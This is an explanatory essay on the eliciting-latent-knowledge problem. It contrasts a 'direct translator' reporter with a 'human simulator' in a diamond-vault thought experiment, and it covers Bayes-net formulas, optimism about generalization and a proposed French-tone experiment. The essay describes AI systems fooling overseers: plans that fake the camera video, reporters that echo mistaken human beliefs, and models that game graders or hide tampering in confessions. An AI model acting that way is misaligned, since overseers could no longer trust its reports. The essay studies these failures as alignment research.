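# Direct translator or human simulator: which way of answering will a trained reporter learn?

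## A predictor, a reporter and two ways of answering

Eliciting latent knowledge is the machine learning problem of getting a trained model to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that people cannot check themselves. For instance, a model that forecasts what a camera will show may have to keep track of many things outside the camera's view. Facts that the questioner cares about but cannot observe directly are *latent variables*. The obvious way to find them out is to train a second component to answer questions, using ones people can already answer. But this component could fit the training equally well in at least two different ways, by reporting what the forecasting model has worked out or by predicting what a person would say.

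Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on making AI systems safe. Their running example is a vault.

### The diamond and the camera

In a thought experiment, a building holds a diamond, a camera, and many locks, doors and other devices that a computer can operate. The owner can watch the video but does not know how to work the devices, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the *predictor*, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge forecast videos good or bad. Another model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure looks for a sequence of actions whose forecast video people would like.

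The search rates plans by their videos, not by what happens to the diamond, so a plan that keeps the diamond in place can get the same rating as one in which a thief takes it while a screen in front of the lens goes on showing the old scene. Reading the plan may not help either, because its actions may be far too complicated for anyone to follow. More cameras would catch some tricks, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have them. But they do not want to depend on extra cameras, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system is a bad position to be in.

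The problem looks solvable because the predictor probably holds the missing fact. Once the screen is up, the camera no longer shows the room, and a predictor that still forecasts the video correctly must reflect the screen somewhere in its computation. In that sense it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps the model forecast correctly. A predictor that forecast an unchanged picture merely because pictures of vaults seldom change would not know about the theft, and a wrong answer drawn from it would be due to ignorance.

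To learn the fact from the predictor, the builders add a *reporter*, a trained component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in natural language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training it requires correct answers, so people label only the questions they are sure about. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI, whose plans people can fully follow, run the vault for this purpose. It may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people notice at once. Nobody can reliably label the cases in which people would be fooled, which are the cases the owner wants a reporter for. The builders hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer the hard ones honestly.

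### Two reporters that pass the same training

The owner wants a *direct translator*, a reporter that maps the predictor's beliefs about the world into human concepts and answers from them. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks in coarser terms, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The translator finds the points where the diamond is, checks which of the person's places they fall in, and answers accordingly. Such a map, from states of the predictor's world model to states of the human's, is a *correspondence*. The correspondence for a real predictor might be much less tidy, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise general way to specify it.

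A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the observations (the video so far, the actions and the forecast video) would conclude, and gives that as its answer. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has computed, including the part that reflects the screen. Christiano and colleagues say that the translator fills in what the human *should* believe, while the simulator fills in what the human *would* believe. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* expresses the contrast mathematically, and defines an idealized human's answer as the one that follows from updating probabilities on the observations alone.

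Here is how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | The theft, then an empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The video is the same when the diamond is safe and when a fake hides the theft, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), uses such a pair of cases to distinguish the two reporters. A camera fault that made the pedestal look empty would also distinguish them, because the simulator would report a theft that never happened.

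The human simulator can give false answers without intending to deceive anyone. It predicts what a person would conclude, and the same procedure produces a true answer about the visible theft and a false one about the hidden theft. This requires no goal of its own and no awareness of being in training, unlike a scheming model, which behaves well in training to gain the freedom to pursue other goals later. The theft originates in a search that selects plans with good-looking videos, not in the reporter. The simulator provides no check on that search because it says "yes" whenever a viewer would, including when the plan has fooled the viewer.

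### Why the training score leaves the choice open

During training, a number called the *loss* measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the model's internal parameters in small steps to bring that number down. In the simplest case the loss is just the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, write it for a model $h$ and a training sample $S$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$:

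$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

Say the sample holds ten thousand questions about safe diamonds and visible thefts, all correctly labeled. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every question correctly, so both have a loss of zero, and ten thousand more questions of the same kind would not change that. Wrong labels would give the simulator the lower loss, because it copies people's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the translator or the simulator.

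Testing a model on examples held back from training, as engineers usually do, does not distinguish the two reporters. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the standard theory of learning assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the *training distribution*, and with the same frequencies. Questions held back from the vault's training set are still questions that people could label, and both reporters answer them perfectly. They give different answers only on scenes that the labeling procedure leaves out.

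The same difficulty arises outside the imaginary diamond example. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports examples from medical imaging, language processing and several other fields in which one training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Those models can behave very differently when used in other settings.

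Something besides fit therefore has to settle which model comes out. The general name for it is *inductive bias*. A definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, covers "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Sometimes the engineers supply the bias on purpose. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an easy case: data points that lie on a straight line, and a polynomial with many powers of $x$ to fit them,

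$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \dots + w_J x^J.$$

If $J$ is large, many settings of the coefficients give curves that pass exactly through every point, and all of them except the straight line bend somewhere between the points. Let the loss be the misfit to the data plus a penalty, $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, which weights higher powers more heavily. All the exact fits have zero misfit, but the straight line has the smallest penalty because it sets every coefficient from $w_2$ upward to zero. A penalty that selects among fits in this way is called a *regularizer*, and much of the argument about reporters concerns whether some regularizer would reliably give the direct translator a lower loss than the human simulator.

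The training method can also create a bias without any penalty. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a result about linear regression with at least as many adjustable coefficients as data points, where infinitely many solutions may fit the data perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version of the method, provably settles on the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Nobody has a comparably exact result for large neural networks, but there too the method favors some solutions over others. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, says the AI might choose between the truth and what the questioner believes "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin." Those reasons are the inductive bias, and the dispute is over which way of answering it favors.

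Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana." It fits every label collected in 2021, but they expect realistic regularization to get rid of it. The human simulator is a much more serious rival to the direct translator because it contains no arbitrary exception. It follows one rule throughout, and that rule fairly describes where the labels came from. A general preference for simple functions does not obviously count against it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity with its accuracy on new data. Even if there were one, it would not help choose between two reporters that are both right on all new data that resembles the training data.

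### Older names and present positions

The names "direct translator" and "human simulator" come from the 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Earlier that year, Christiano had described an *intended policy*, which answers honestly to the best of the AI's ability, and an *instrumental policy*, which answers well only because good answers earn a low loss. The instrumental policy is a broader idea than the human simulator. Predicting what a person would say is one way to earn a low loss when people write the labels, but the grader might also be a panel of experts or another AI. A model that answers whatever its evaluator would judge true is an *evaluation simulator*.

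The worry is older than either pair of names. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagined people teaching an AI what a strawberry is by showing it examples they had chosen. The AI might instead learn about the people who chose them. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same counterexample as theirs. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) still use both of the newer names in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to explain the purpose of their training method.

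Researchers ask two different questions about whether training will find the direct translator or the human simulator when the predictor is powerful and the labels are limited to those people can give. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works whatever the predictor is like inside, so they reject a method if there is even one coherent case, however unlikely, in which training would find the human simulator. Others want to know what will happen with the models that companies actually build. A person could accept every counterexample and still expect to get the direct translator in practice.

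Many machine-learning researchers expect training to produce a direct translator. They reason that the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and that putting this into words is the natural way to answer. The Alignment Research Center describes a common version of this optimism, in which a system learns honesty early in training and keeps it because staying honest takes only small changes at each step. The strawberry example suggests the opposite view: human labels are strictly speaking evidence about the labeler, and a capable enough learner will model the labeler. Christiano and colleagues think the outcome depends on which reporter is simpler to describe or faster to run, and they argue that a predictor could be so large and so foreign to human concepts that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. A third possibility is a *mixed reporter*, which the Alignment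 Research Center thinks is a likely result when a predictor has several distinct ways of modeling the world. Such a reporter translates some of them and falls back on simulating a person for the rest.

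## The two reporters written as probability calculations

In 2021 Christiano wrote the two ways of answering as two short formulas. They treat the predictor and the person as reasoners who each have a model of the world, see the same video, and use the rules of probability to update their beliefs. The formulas show where a faked video makes the two answers differ, and by how much.

### Inference in a small Bayes net

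A *Bayes net* is a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The arrows never lead round in a circle. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

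Suppose the vault's owner has a Bayes net with three variables: whether a thief takes the diamond, whether a screen hides the theft from the camera, and what the video shows. The screen depends on the theft, because only a thief would bring one, and the video depends on both. The owner puts the chance of a theft at 0.1 and the chance that a thief uses a screen to fake the video at 0.001. The diamond is then safe with probability 0.9, stolen in plain view with probability 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999, and stolen behind a faked video with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

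*Inference* means working out the unknown variables from the known ones. The owner fixes the video at what it showed, throws out every state of affairs that conflicts with it, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is easy to do by hand with three variables. In a large net, drawing a random state of affairs is still easy, because you start at the top and draw each variable in turn, but working back from an observation to its most likely explanations can be extremely hard. A realistic model would probably only approximate inference.

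Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason in this way, but with different nets. The predictor's net may mix high-level variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room, with low-level ones, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the plan and the first part of the video, infers everything else, and outputs probabilities for the rest of the video. The person sees the plan and the whole video, does inference in the human net, and answers from the variables the question is about.

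### Two world models and a map between them

Christiano's formulas leave out the graph and keep what it computes. The human world model is $W = (S, P, \Omega, O)$, where

- $S$ is the set of *trajectories*, each a complete course of events, such as a list of solid objects and how they move over time;
- $P$ gives every trajectory a probability, which reflects both how things are likely to start (cars are probably on the road) and how they are likely to go on (most objects roughly obey Newton's laws);
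- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as videos;
- $O$ is the function that says what a person would observe on each trajectory.

The predictor has a model of the same form, $W' = (S', P', \Omega, O')$. The two models share only $\Omega$, because both deal with the same videos. A person's trajectories contain whole objects, but the predictor's might contain small parts that move separately, and the predictor might sort plants into classes that don't include "tree."

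Questions in ordinary language get their meaning from the human model. Christiano therefore assumes a function, $\text{Answer}(q, p)$, that takes a question $q$ and a probability distribution $p$ over $S$ and returns a reply in words. The question "Is there a cat in the room?" might get the reply that there was one until recently but it has probably left. An idealized person who sees the observations $\omega$ updates on them and then applies this function:

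$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

The predictor's beliefs are about $S'$, so the translator has to convert them first. This is the job of the correspondence, a function $c$ from $S'$ to $S$:

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

Applying $c$ to a distribution over predictor states gives each human state the total probability of the predictor states that map to it. For example, a vast number of arrangements of carbon atoms might all map to "the diamond is on the pedestal."

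The map $c$ discards information. If the predictor tracks bacteria and the human model doesn't include them, $c$ keeps the fact that Alice is sick but drops the reason, so from the human point of view her illness is partly chance. Christiano at first thought this loss might be a severe problem, because tiny machines that people have no concept of could steer events while everything people can describe looked fine. He later came to think, tentatively, that it was probably not the main danger, because events people can't understand hurt them only through consequences they can understand, and the translator can report those.

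### The indirect route through the video

HumanAnswer doesn't contain $c$, but a human simulator attached to a predictor still gets from $S'$ to $S$. It does so by way of the video:

$$c^*(s')=P\big(s \mid O(s)=O'(s')\big)$$

The calculation starts with a state of the predictor's world model, derives what the camera would show in that state, and then derives what a person would believe on seeing it. It gives a probability distribution over human states, whereas $c$ gives a single state.

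In one state of the predictor's model, the diamond is on the pedestal. In another, the diamond is gone and a screen shows the old scene. The direct map $c$ sends the first state to "real" and the second to "faked." Both states produce the same video, so $c^*$ must send them to the same output. That output is approximately "real," because people think fakes are rare.

It follows that the simulator makes no use of the predictor's opinion about whether a given video is genuine. Once the video $\omega$ is fixed, every predictor state that still has any probability is one that produces $\omega$, and $c^*$ gives the same result for all of them. Averaging identical results changes nothing, whatever the weights:

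$$\sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega)\;c^*(s') \;=\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)$$

The right-hand side is the distribution in HumanAnswer, and $P'$ no longer appears. The predictor could assign a probability of 51% or 99.9% to a theft behind the screen, and the simulator would give the same answer.

### A faked video and a visible theft

Suppose the AI system proposes a sophisticated plan. The predictor models what the plan does to the locks and the camera, and assigns 0.95 to "stolen, video faked" and 0.05 to "safe." The owner can read the plan but can't understand it, and so keeps the probabilities from the small net above. The video shows the diamond.

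| State of the world | Owner before the video | What the video would show | Owner after seeing the diamond | Predictor after the same video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | The diamond | 0.9999 | 0.05 |
| Stolen in plain view | 0.0999 | The theft | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen, video faked | 0.0001 | The diamond | 0.0001 | 0.95 |

Both of the states that the predictor considers possible would put the diamond on the video, so seeing it there doesn't change the predictor's figures. The translator carries them over to the human states and answers that the diamond is safe with probability 5%. For the simulator, the video rules out a theft in plain view and leaves

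$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{diamond on video})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.0001}\approx 0.9999,$$

so it answers 99.99%.

Before watching the video, the owner thought "safe" was 9,000 times as likely as "stolen, video faked." The ratio is still 9,000 to 1 afterward, because the video would look the same in both cases. Another hour of footage from the same camera would not change it. The simulator is confident only because the owner believes fakes are rare, which is reasonable for burglars in general but badly wrong for this plan.

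With a clumsy plan, the video shows a thief walking out with the diamond. Only one of the owner's three states, "stolen in plain view", fits the video, so its probability becomes 0.0999/0.0999 = 1. The predictor also gives it probability 1, provided its model excludes a staged theft. Both reporters answer that the diamond has zero chance of being safe. Training examples are like this one, so they don't reveal the 95-point gap between the reporters' answers in the other case.

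The vault's search procedure has to judge plans before anyone carries them out, when there is only a forecast. The simulator then averages over the videos that the predictor expects. Suppose the predictor gives a third plan a 0.6 probability of a hidden theft, 0.3 of a visible theft and 0.1 of a safe diamond. The translator answers 10%. The video will look fine with probability 0.7, so the simulator answers 0.7 × 0.9999 + 0.3 × 0, or about 70%. Here the predictor's knowledge affects the simulator's answer, but only through what the camera will show.

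### A world in which the correspondence is easy to write down

Christiano and colleagues describe a world where "what the predictor really believes, in human terms" has a definite meaning, for anyone who suspects it has none. That world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

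The predictor knows these rules and has a probability for every possible history of the grid. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They explain these numbers with a short list of objects, such as one that stays still and one of size five that moves diagonally, and they call anything confusing "active" or "stable". Each familiar object is a particular pattern of cells, so the correspondence is a dictionary that matches objects to patterns.

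If someone asks whether a diagonal mover is at a certain place at a certain time, the translator looks up the mover's pattern and adds the probabilities of all grid histories with that pattern there and then. The simulator takes each history, computes the block counts it would produce, works out what objects a person would infer from those counts, and averages the results, weighted by the predictor's probabilities. Two histories with the same counts contribute the same belief, even if one contains the object and the other doesn't.

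### When a correspondence exists

In the Game of Life example, $c$ exists by construction. For a trained predictor, Christiano and colleagues argue intuitively that $c$ should exist. They reason that both world models forecast well because each corresponds somehow to reality, so it should be possible to map the predictor's model to reality and then to the human model.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a firmer result for a restricted case, where two reasoners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for all of the dependence between the two observables. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if each observable alone determines hers. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium.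 Any one chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, distant chunks carry no further information about one another.

This is some reason to expect everyday concepts to have counterparts inside a good predictor. It doesn't help much with faked videos, because a video that looks the same whether or not the diamond is there can't determine which is true. The theorem has an approximate version that tolerates a little uncertainty on average, but fakes are too rare to affect the average much. In the owner's small net, the video leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe, and a map could meet a standard that strict while being wrong about every fake.

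*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a stronger assumption about $c$ and gets a stronger result. It treats the AI's internal features and the human concepts as lists of numbers, and assumes that a linear map turns one list into the other. Feedback on situations that people understand then leaves no ambiguity about the rest, provided that those situations are varied enough. In the vault, a hidden screen might involve an internal feature that never varies in the labeled examples. The labels would then give no information about how to translate that feature.

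*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes the mismatch away by having the AI and its developers share one set of variables, which makes $c$ unnecessary. The three-state example has no mismatch either. "Stolen, video faked" means the same to the predictor and the owner, but the reporters still disagree because the predictor and the owner give that state different probabilities. The simulator can therefore be wrong even without foreign concepts. Foreign concepts matter because they make $c$ longer to specify, and the argument about which reporter is simpler depends on that length.

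### The objection that real networks are not Bayes nets

Nobody draws a graph or fills in probability tables when training a neural network. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor will be much messier than a Bayes net. They expect it to use rules of thumb, different models for different situations, deduction, learning of its own, and algorithms that nobody has thought of.

They reply that a predictor could reason like this about at least some things, which is enough, by their worst-case standard, to count against a method that fails here. The case is also easy, because the honest answer is clear and there is a procedure for computing it. It would be odd for a reporter to answer honestly about a messy predictor but not about a tidy one. They think messiness is more likely to make honest reporting harder, although it might delay the failure until the predictor is larger. As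 a caricature, they imagine a method that fails once a pure Bayes net has $10^9$ parameters but works up to $10^{12}$ in a messy system, where most parameters don't belong to any single model that does inference.

That reply covers only the worst case. Forecasts about actual models also depend on how closely real networks approximate Bayesian inference, and in small controlled tasks they come very close. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks where the correct probabilities are known exactly. One task used hidden Markov models, simple Bayes nets in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and produces a visible symbol each time. Every sequence came from a freshly drawn model, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing. A transformer with 2.7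 million parameters made forecasts whose largest error in the probability of any event averaged under 2 percentage points. Simpler networks of matched size did worse by orders of magnitude. The tasks all let a reasoner absorb the evidence step by step, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the result covers Bayesian reasoning in general.

Correct forecasts alone don't reveal how a network arrives at them. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examines the internal activations of a transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. The correct beliefs about those states, plotted for all possible sequences, form a fractal, and a linear map recovered the same fractal from the activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that such beliefs are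 also represented linearly in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time.

These experiments make the Bayes net a more realistic test case than the objection suggests. But reading the model's beliefs was much easier here because the researchers had chosen the hidden process themselves and could compute the correct belief for every sequence. The vault's owner can't do that for the plans that fake the video.

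## The view that training will find honest translation

The vault's owner can't work out the right answer for a plan that fakes the video, but many researchers think the owner may not need to. They expect that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions honestly will also answer honestly when the questions are too hard for people to check. This expectation is usually called *optimism about generalization*.

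### Training on questions people can answer

Christiano described the plain version of the strategy in 2021. His example is an AI that makes money for its owner and also learns to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired the owner $1,000. As with the vault, the builders train it only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope it will use everything it knows to answer the rest. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell the owner about the merger, and if it inferred the merger from a month of talks between executives, it should mention the talks. The owner wants facts about the world here, so the AI doesn't have to explain its own decisions.

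Christiano and colleagues picture the vault's reporter as a second output stage attached to the predictor. The predictor first infers what is happening and then turns the result into a video. The reporter shares the first step but turns the result into an answer, so the human labels only have to train the new stage. They call it "prima facie plausible" that such a reporter would stay honest on hard questions.

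### The argument from economy

The shared first step is the main reason for optimism. Answering "Is the diamond still in the room?" mostly requires working out what a plan does to the locks, the camera and the thief, and the predictor has already done that. A direct translator only has to find the result and put it into words, while a human simulator has to do a second round of inference in a person's model of the world, which gives the same answers on the training questions. If training favors solutions that need little computation beyond the predictor's, it should favor the translator. The translator finds the diamond's location in the same way whether or not a person could have checked it.

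Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make a similar argument about weak supervisors who train stronger models. They wanted to know how people could supervise models much smarter than themselves. They concede that the strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor, mistakes included, since that is what it is trained to do. But they argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor only needs to draw out that ability, not teach it. They think this should be feasible when the relevant concept is "salient" inside the model, meaning roughly that it is represented prominently enough for training to pick it up easily.

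Christiano adds a reason to expect honest reporting to generalize better than good decision-making. There is a single intended way to translate from the AI's world model to a person's, so a reporter that learns it on easy questions can also use it on hard ones. Good decisions in different situations needn't follow any common rule, so a model that has learned to make them in some situations may have learned little about how to make them in others.

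### Who expects honesty to carry over

By 2021 Christiano had spent seven years talking to machine-learning researchers about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some strategy that would make smart enough models report their beliefs honestly. He had mostly avoided the plain strategy himself because he feared it would produce a model that games its training. Many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. Christiano disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

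Some researchers have stated the optimistic view. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, proposes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* to train a large model on questions people can answer so that it extends the concept "truth" to questions they can't. Early experiments gave the idea some support. For example, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that language models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions almost as well as models trained on hard ones.

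Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, make a newer version of the argument in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Their model follows its answer with a "confession," a second output rewarded only for honesty about whether the answer met its requirements. If the model admits to cheating, it keeps the reward that the cheating earned. They argue that telling the truth is then "the path of least resistance."

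Their example is a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a correct program and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a bad one, so cheating earns more. In the confession, a denial might again fool the judge half the time, but the model can support an admission by showing how it cheated. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more than denying it. In a test with a deliberately weak judge, confessions became more accurate during training even while the model learned to fool the same judge about its main answers.

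This works when the judge can check an admission, which may not be possible with a faked video. One reply to Barak and colleagues describes an AI that says whatever a person would have said after looking at the easily measured signals. If it answers "this is fine," checking the answer is as hard as checking the original work, and honesty has no obvious advantage. Another comment gives an example in which the judge would notice hidden tampering 0.1% of the time but would fail to understand an honest account of it 5% of the time. A model that maximizes reward would then admit to some minor fault and leave out the tampering. The counterargument is that a model can seldom predict exactly what a judge will miss, so telling the truth is usually safer. This offers some hope for models that are not very good at predicting their judges.

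Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic about alignment. His reasons in *Alignment is not solved* are mostly about models whose outputs people can still read and understand. He calls supervising models whose actions people no longer understand "an unsolved problem." In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program tested methods for getting truthful answers where humans can't supervise, and found none that worked reliably on all three of their challenges.

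### An experiment on questions about French

Christiano thought that researchers could learn a lot about the dispute without waiting for a superhuman predictor. In 2021 he proposed an experiment with a language model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The model has learned to predict both English and French text, but without a large set of translations. The experimenters want it to answer questions in English about French sentences, and they divide the questions into those about grammar, the literal meaning of words, and tone.

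The supervisors in the experiment know no French. They can check grammar in a textbook and meanings in a dictionary, but they have no good way to check whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model has learned something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. The experimenters train it to answer questions about grammar and meaning correctly, then test its answers about tone. Christiano credits the idea of a grid with one missing cell to a talk by the OpenAI researcher John Schulman.

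| | Grammar | Literal meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Its answers sound plausible | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Its answers are accurate | Trained | Trained | Not trained; this is the test |

The middle row is optional, but Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without it. Supervisors who can't judge tone still know what an answer about tone should look like. If the question is whether the author is angry or sad, they can mark down "*en colère* means 'angry'" as the wrong kind of answer. They can also compare the answers with one another and with the dictionary. After these checks, the remaining models should be those that answer truthfully about tone and those that make up convincing answers. Since the model has to answer truthfully about grammar and meaning anyway, doing the same for tone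 might be the easiest thing to learn.

Bilingual speakers then grade the answers about tone, so the result can be checked. Christiano suggests comparing the model with another that was trained on the held-out kind of question, since some kinds are harder than others. He also suggests other ways to split the questions. For example, supervisors could check sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and then test the model on college-level ones. He prefers three to five categories to a thousand because the real problem also has few steps, from questions people answer quickly, through ones that need careful thought or a very thorough analysis, to ones people never get right.

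Christiano thinks it would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views if the model made up convincing answers about tone. The experiment only uses knowledge that the model already has and applies, so the model would be failing to report what it knows rather than lacking ability. Christiano would be fairly skeptical of anyone who accepted such a failure and still expected future systems to generalize better and be honest merely because they were smarter.

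Christiano thought pessimists "should start lightening up" if the model answered well, though he wouldn't take the result as settling the matter. He didn't expect GPT-3 to be capable enough for the human simulator to be a problem yet, so a success would mostly rule out more ordinary ways for honesty to fail. It would also suggest that the human simulator was the main remaining reason for pessimism. Honest answers about French sentences are also close to things that people write, so the model might have learned to give them from its training text. A cleaner test would use a system that plays a game such as StarCraft and has never been trained on text about it.

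Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50% at most, while a researcher who debated the proposal with him put the chance of a negative result above 80%. They disagreed partly about what training for plausibility achieves. Christiano thought enough checks might eliminate nearly every way of answering except the truthful one. The other researcher expected many mixtures of truth and error to survive the checks, with the errors now harder to spot. Both agreed that partial success would be hard to interpret. A model that got most questions about tone right would impress many people, but Christiano's goal is a reporter whose answers reflect everything the system knows.

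### A reporter that reasons on its own

A model could fail the French test without predicting what its supervisors think. It might infer the tone from the literal meanings of the words instead of using its own representation of how the sentence sounds. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats this kind of failure as the basic one. On this reading, the human simulator is a problem because it works out the answer itself instead of reading it from the predictor. A reporter could do this by reasoning as a person would, but it could also use its own concepts and still answer every training question correctly.

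The essay supports this with a case that has no predictor. Suppose builders train an AI directly on questions that people can answer, with no mistakes in the answers. The AI would probably learn to figure out the answer rather than predict what people think, because predicting people would require it to reason as well as a person does and then also represent the result as somebody's opinion. On questions far beyond human ability, it would try to answer correctly but fail, because nothing in its training gave it the means to answer them.

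The optimists therefore need to show that training will produce a reporter that gets its answers from the predictor's knowledge. Showing that "answer correctly" is a simpler objective than "say what a person would say" isn't enough. A reporter that reasons on its own may do a little better than people on some questions, but it has no access to what the predictor knows about the screen in front of the camera. The argument from economy addresses this problem because it compares the effort of reading an answer from the predictor with the effort of working it out again.

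### What the optimistic view assumes

Reading the answer has to take little computation, which may not be the case if the predictor is very large and uses unfamiliar concepts. Burns and colleagues note that the models in their own experiments had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form in human text, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to reach.

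The labels also have to be nearly free of systematic error. In the discussion of Barak and colleagues, one participant defended honesty training on the grounds that language models already learn well from careless human ratings, perhaps because training strengthens something like an honest persona they already contain. Another replied that models tolerate noise much better than bias. Suppose 100 of the vault's 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, neither reporter can predict them, and both have a loss of about 1%. If people make the same mistake whenever the light is poor, the human simulator can predict all 100 errors and has a loss of zero, while the translator's loss is still about 1%.

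Even with perfect labels and an easy translation, training can be expected to find the translator only if no simpler reporter fits the training questions. A predictor that already models people could supply much of what a human simulator needs, which would remove a large part of the simulator's extra complexity. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans will think and say, and they warn that their own results may be too optimistic because their strong models had no such practice at imitating weak ones. The predictor may also contain other information that is easy to read, such as whether the diamond will appear on screen, which it must compute to forecast the video. A reporter that looked this up would be right about every safe diamond and every visible theft, and it would reuse the predictor's work just as the translator does. A preference for simplicity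 is a reason to expect the reporter to read something the predictor has computed, but that could be whether the diamond appears on screen rather than where it is.

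## The view that human labels teach imitation of humans

Some researchers expect training to produce the human simulator. The simplest argument for this is that a label records what a person said about the diamond, so a reporter that predicts what people say fits the labels better wherever people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues concede that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels."

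### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky makes this argument in detail with the example of an AI that is meant to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person puts objects on the pedestal and a second person presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. The button presses are the labels. A farm grows the strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides what it is and presses the button. The AI's builders want it to learn about the strawberry, which is near the start of this chain of causes, but the labels come from the end.

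Concepts nearer the end fit the data better. If a convincing plastic strawberry gets into the training set, the second person presses the button. The concept "strawberry" gets this case wrong, while "thing she takes for a strawberry" gets it right. The later concept also gets the ordinary cases right, because real strawberries are what usually make her think she sees one. In symbols, let $T$ be the truth about the object, $B$ the person's belief and $L$ the label. If the truth affects the label only through her belief, then

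$$H(L \mid B) = H(L \mid B, T) \le H(L \mid T),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits. In the vault, likewise, what the labeler believes about the diamond predicts the label at least as well as where the diamond really is.

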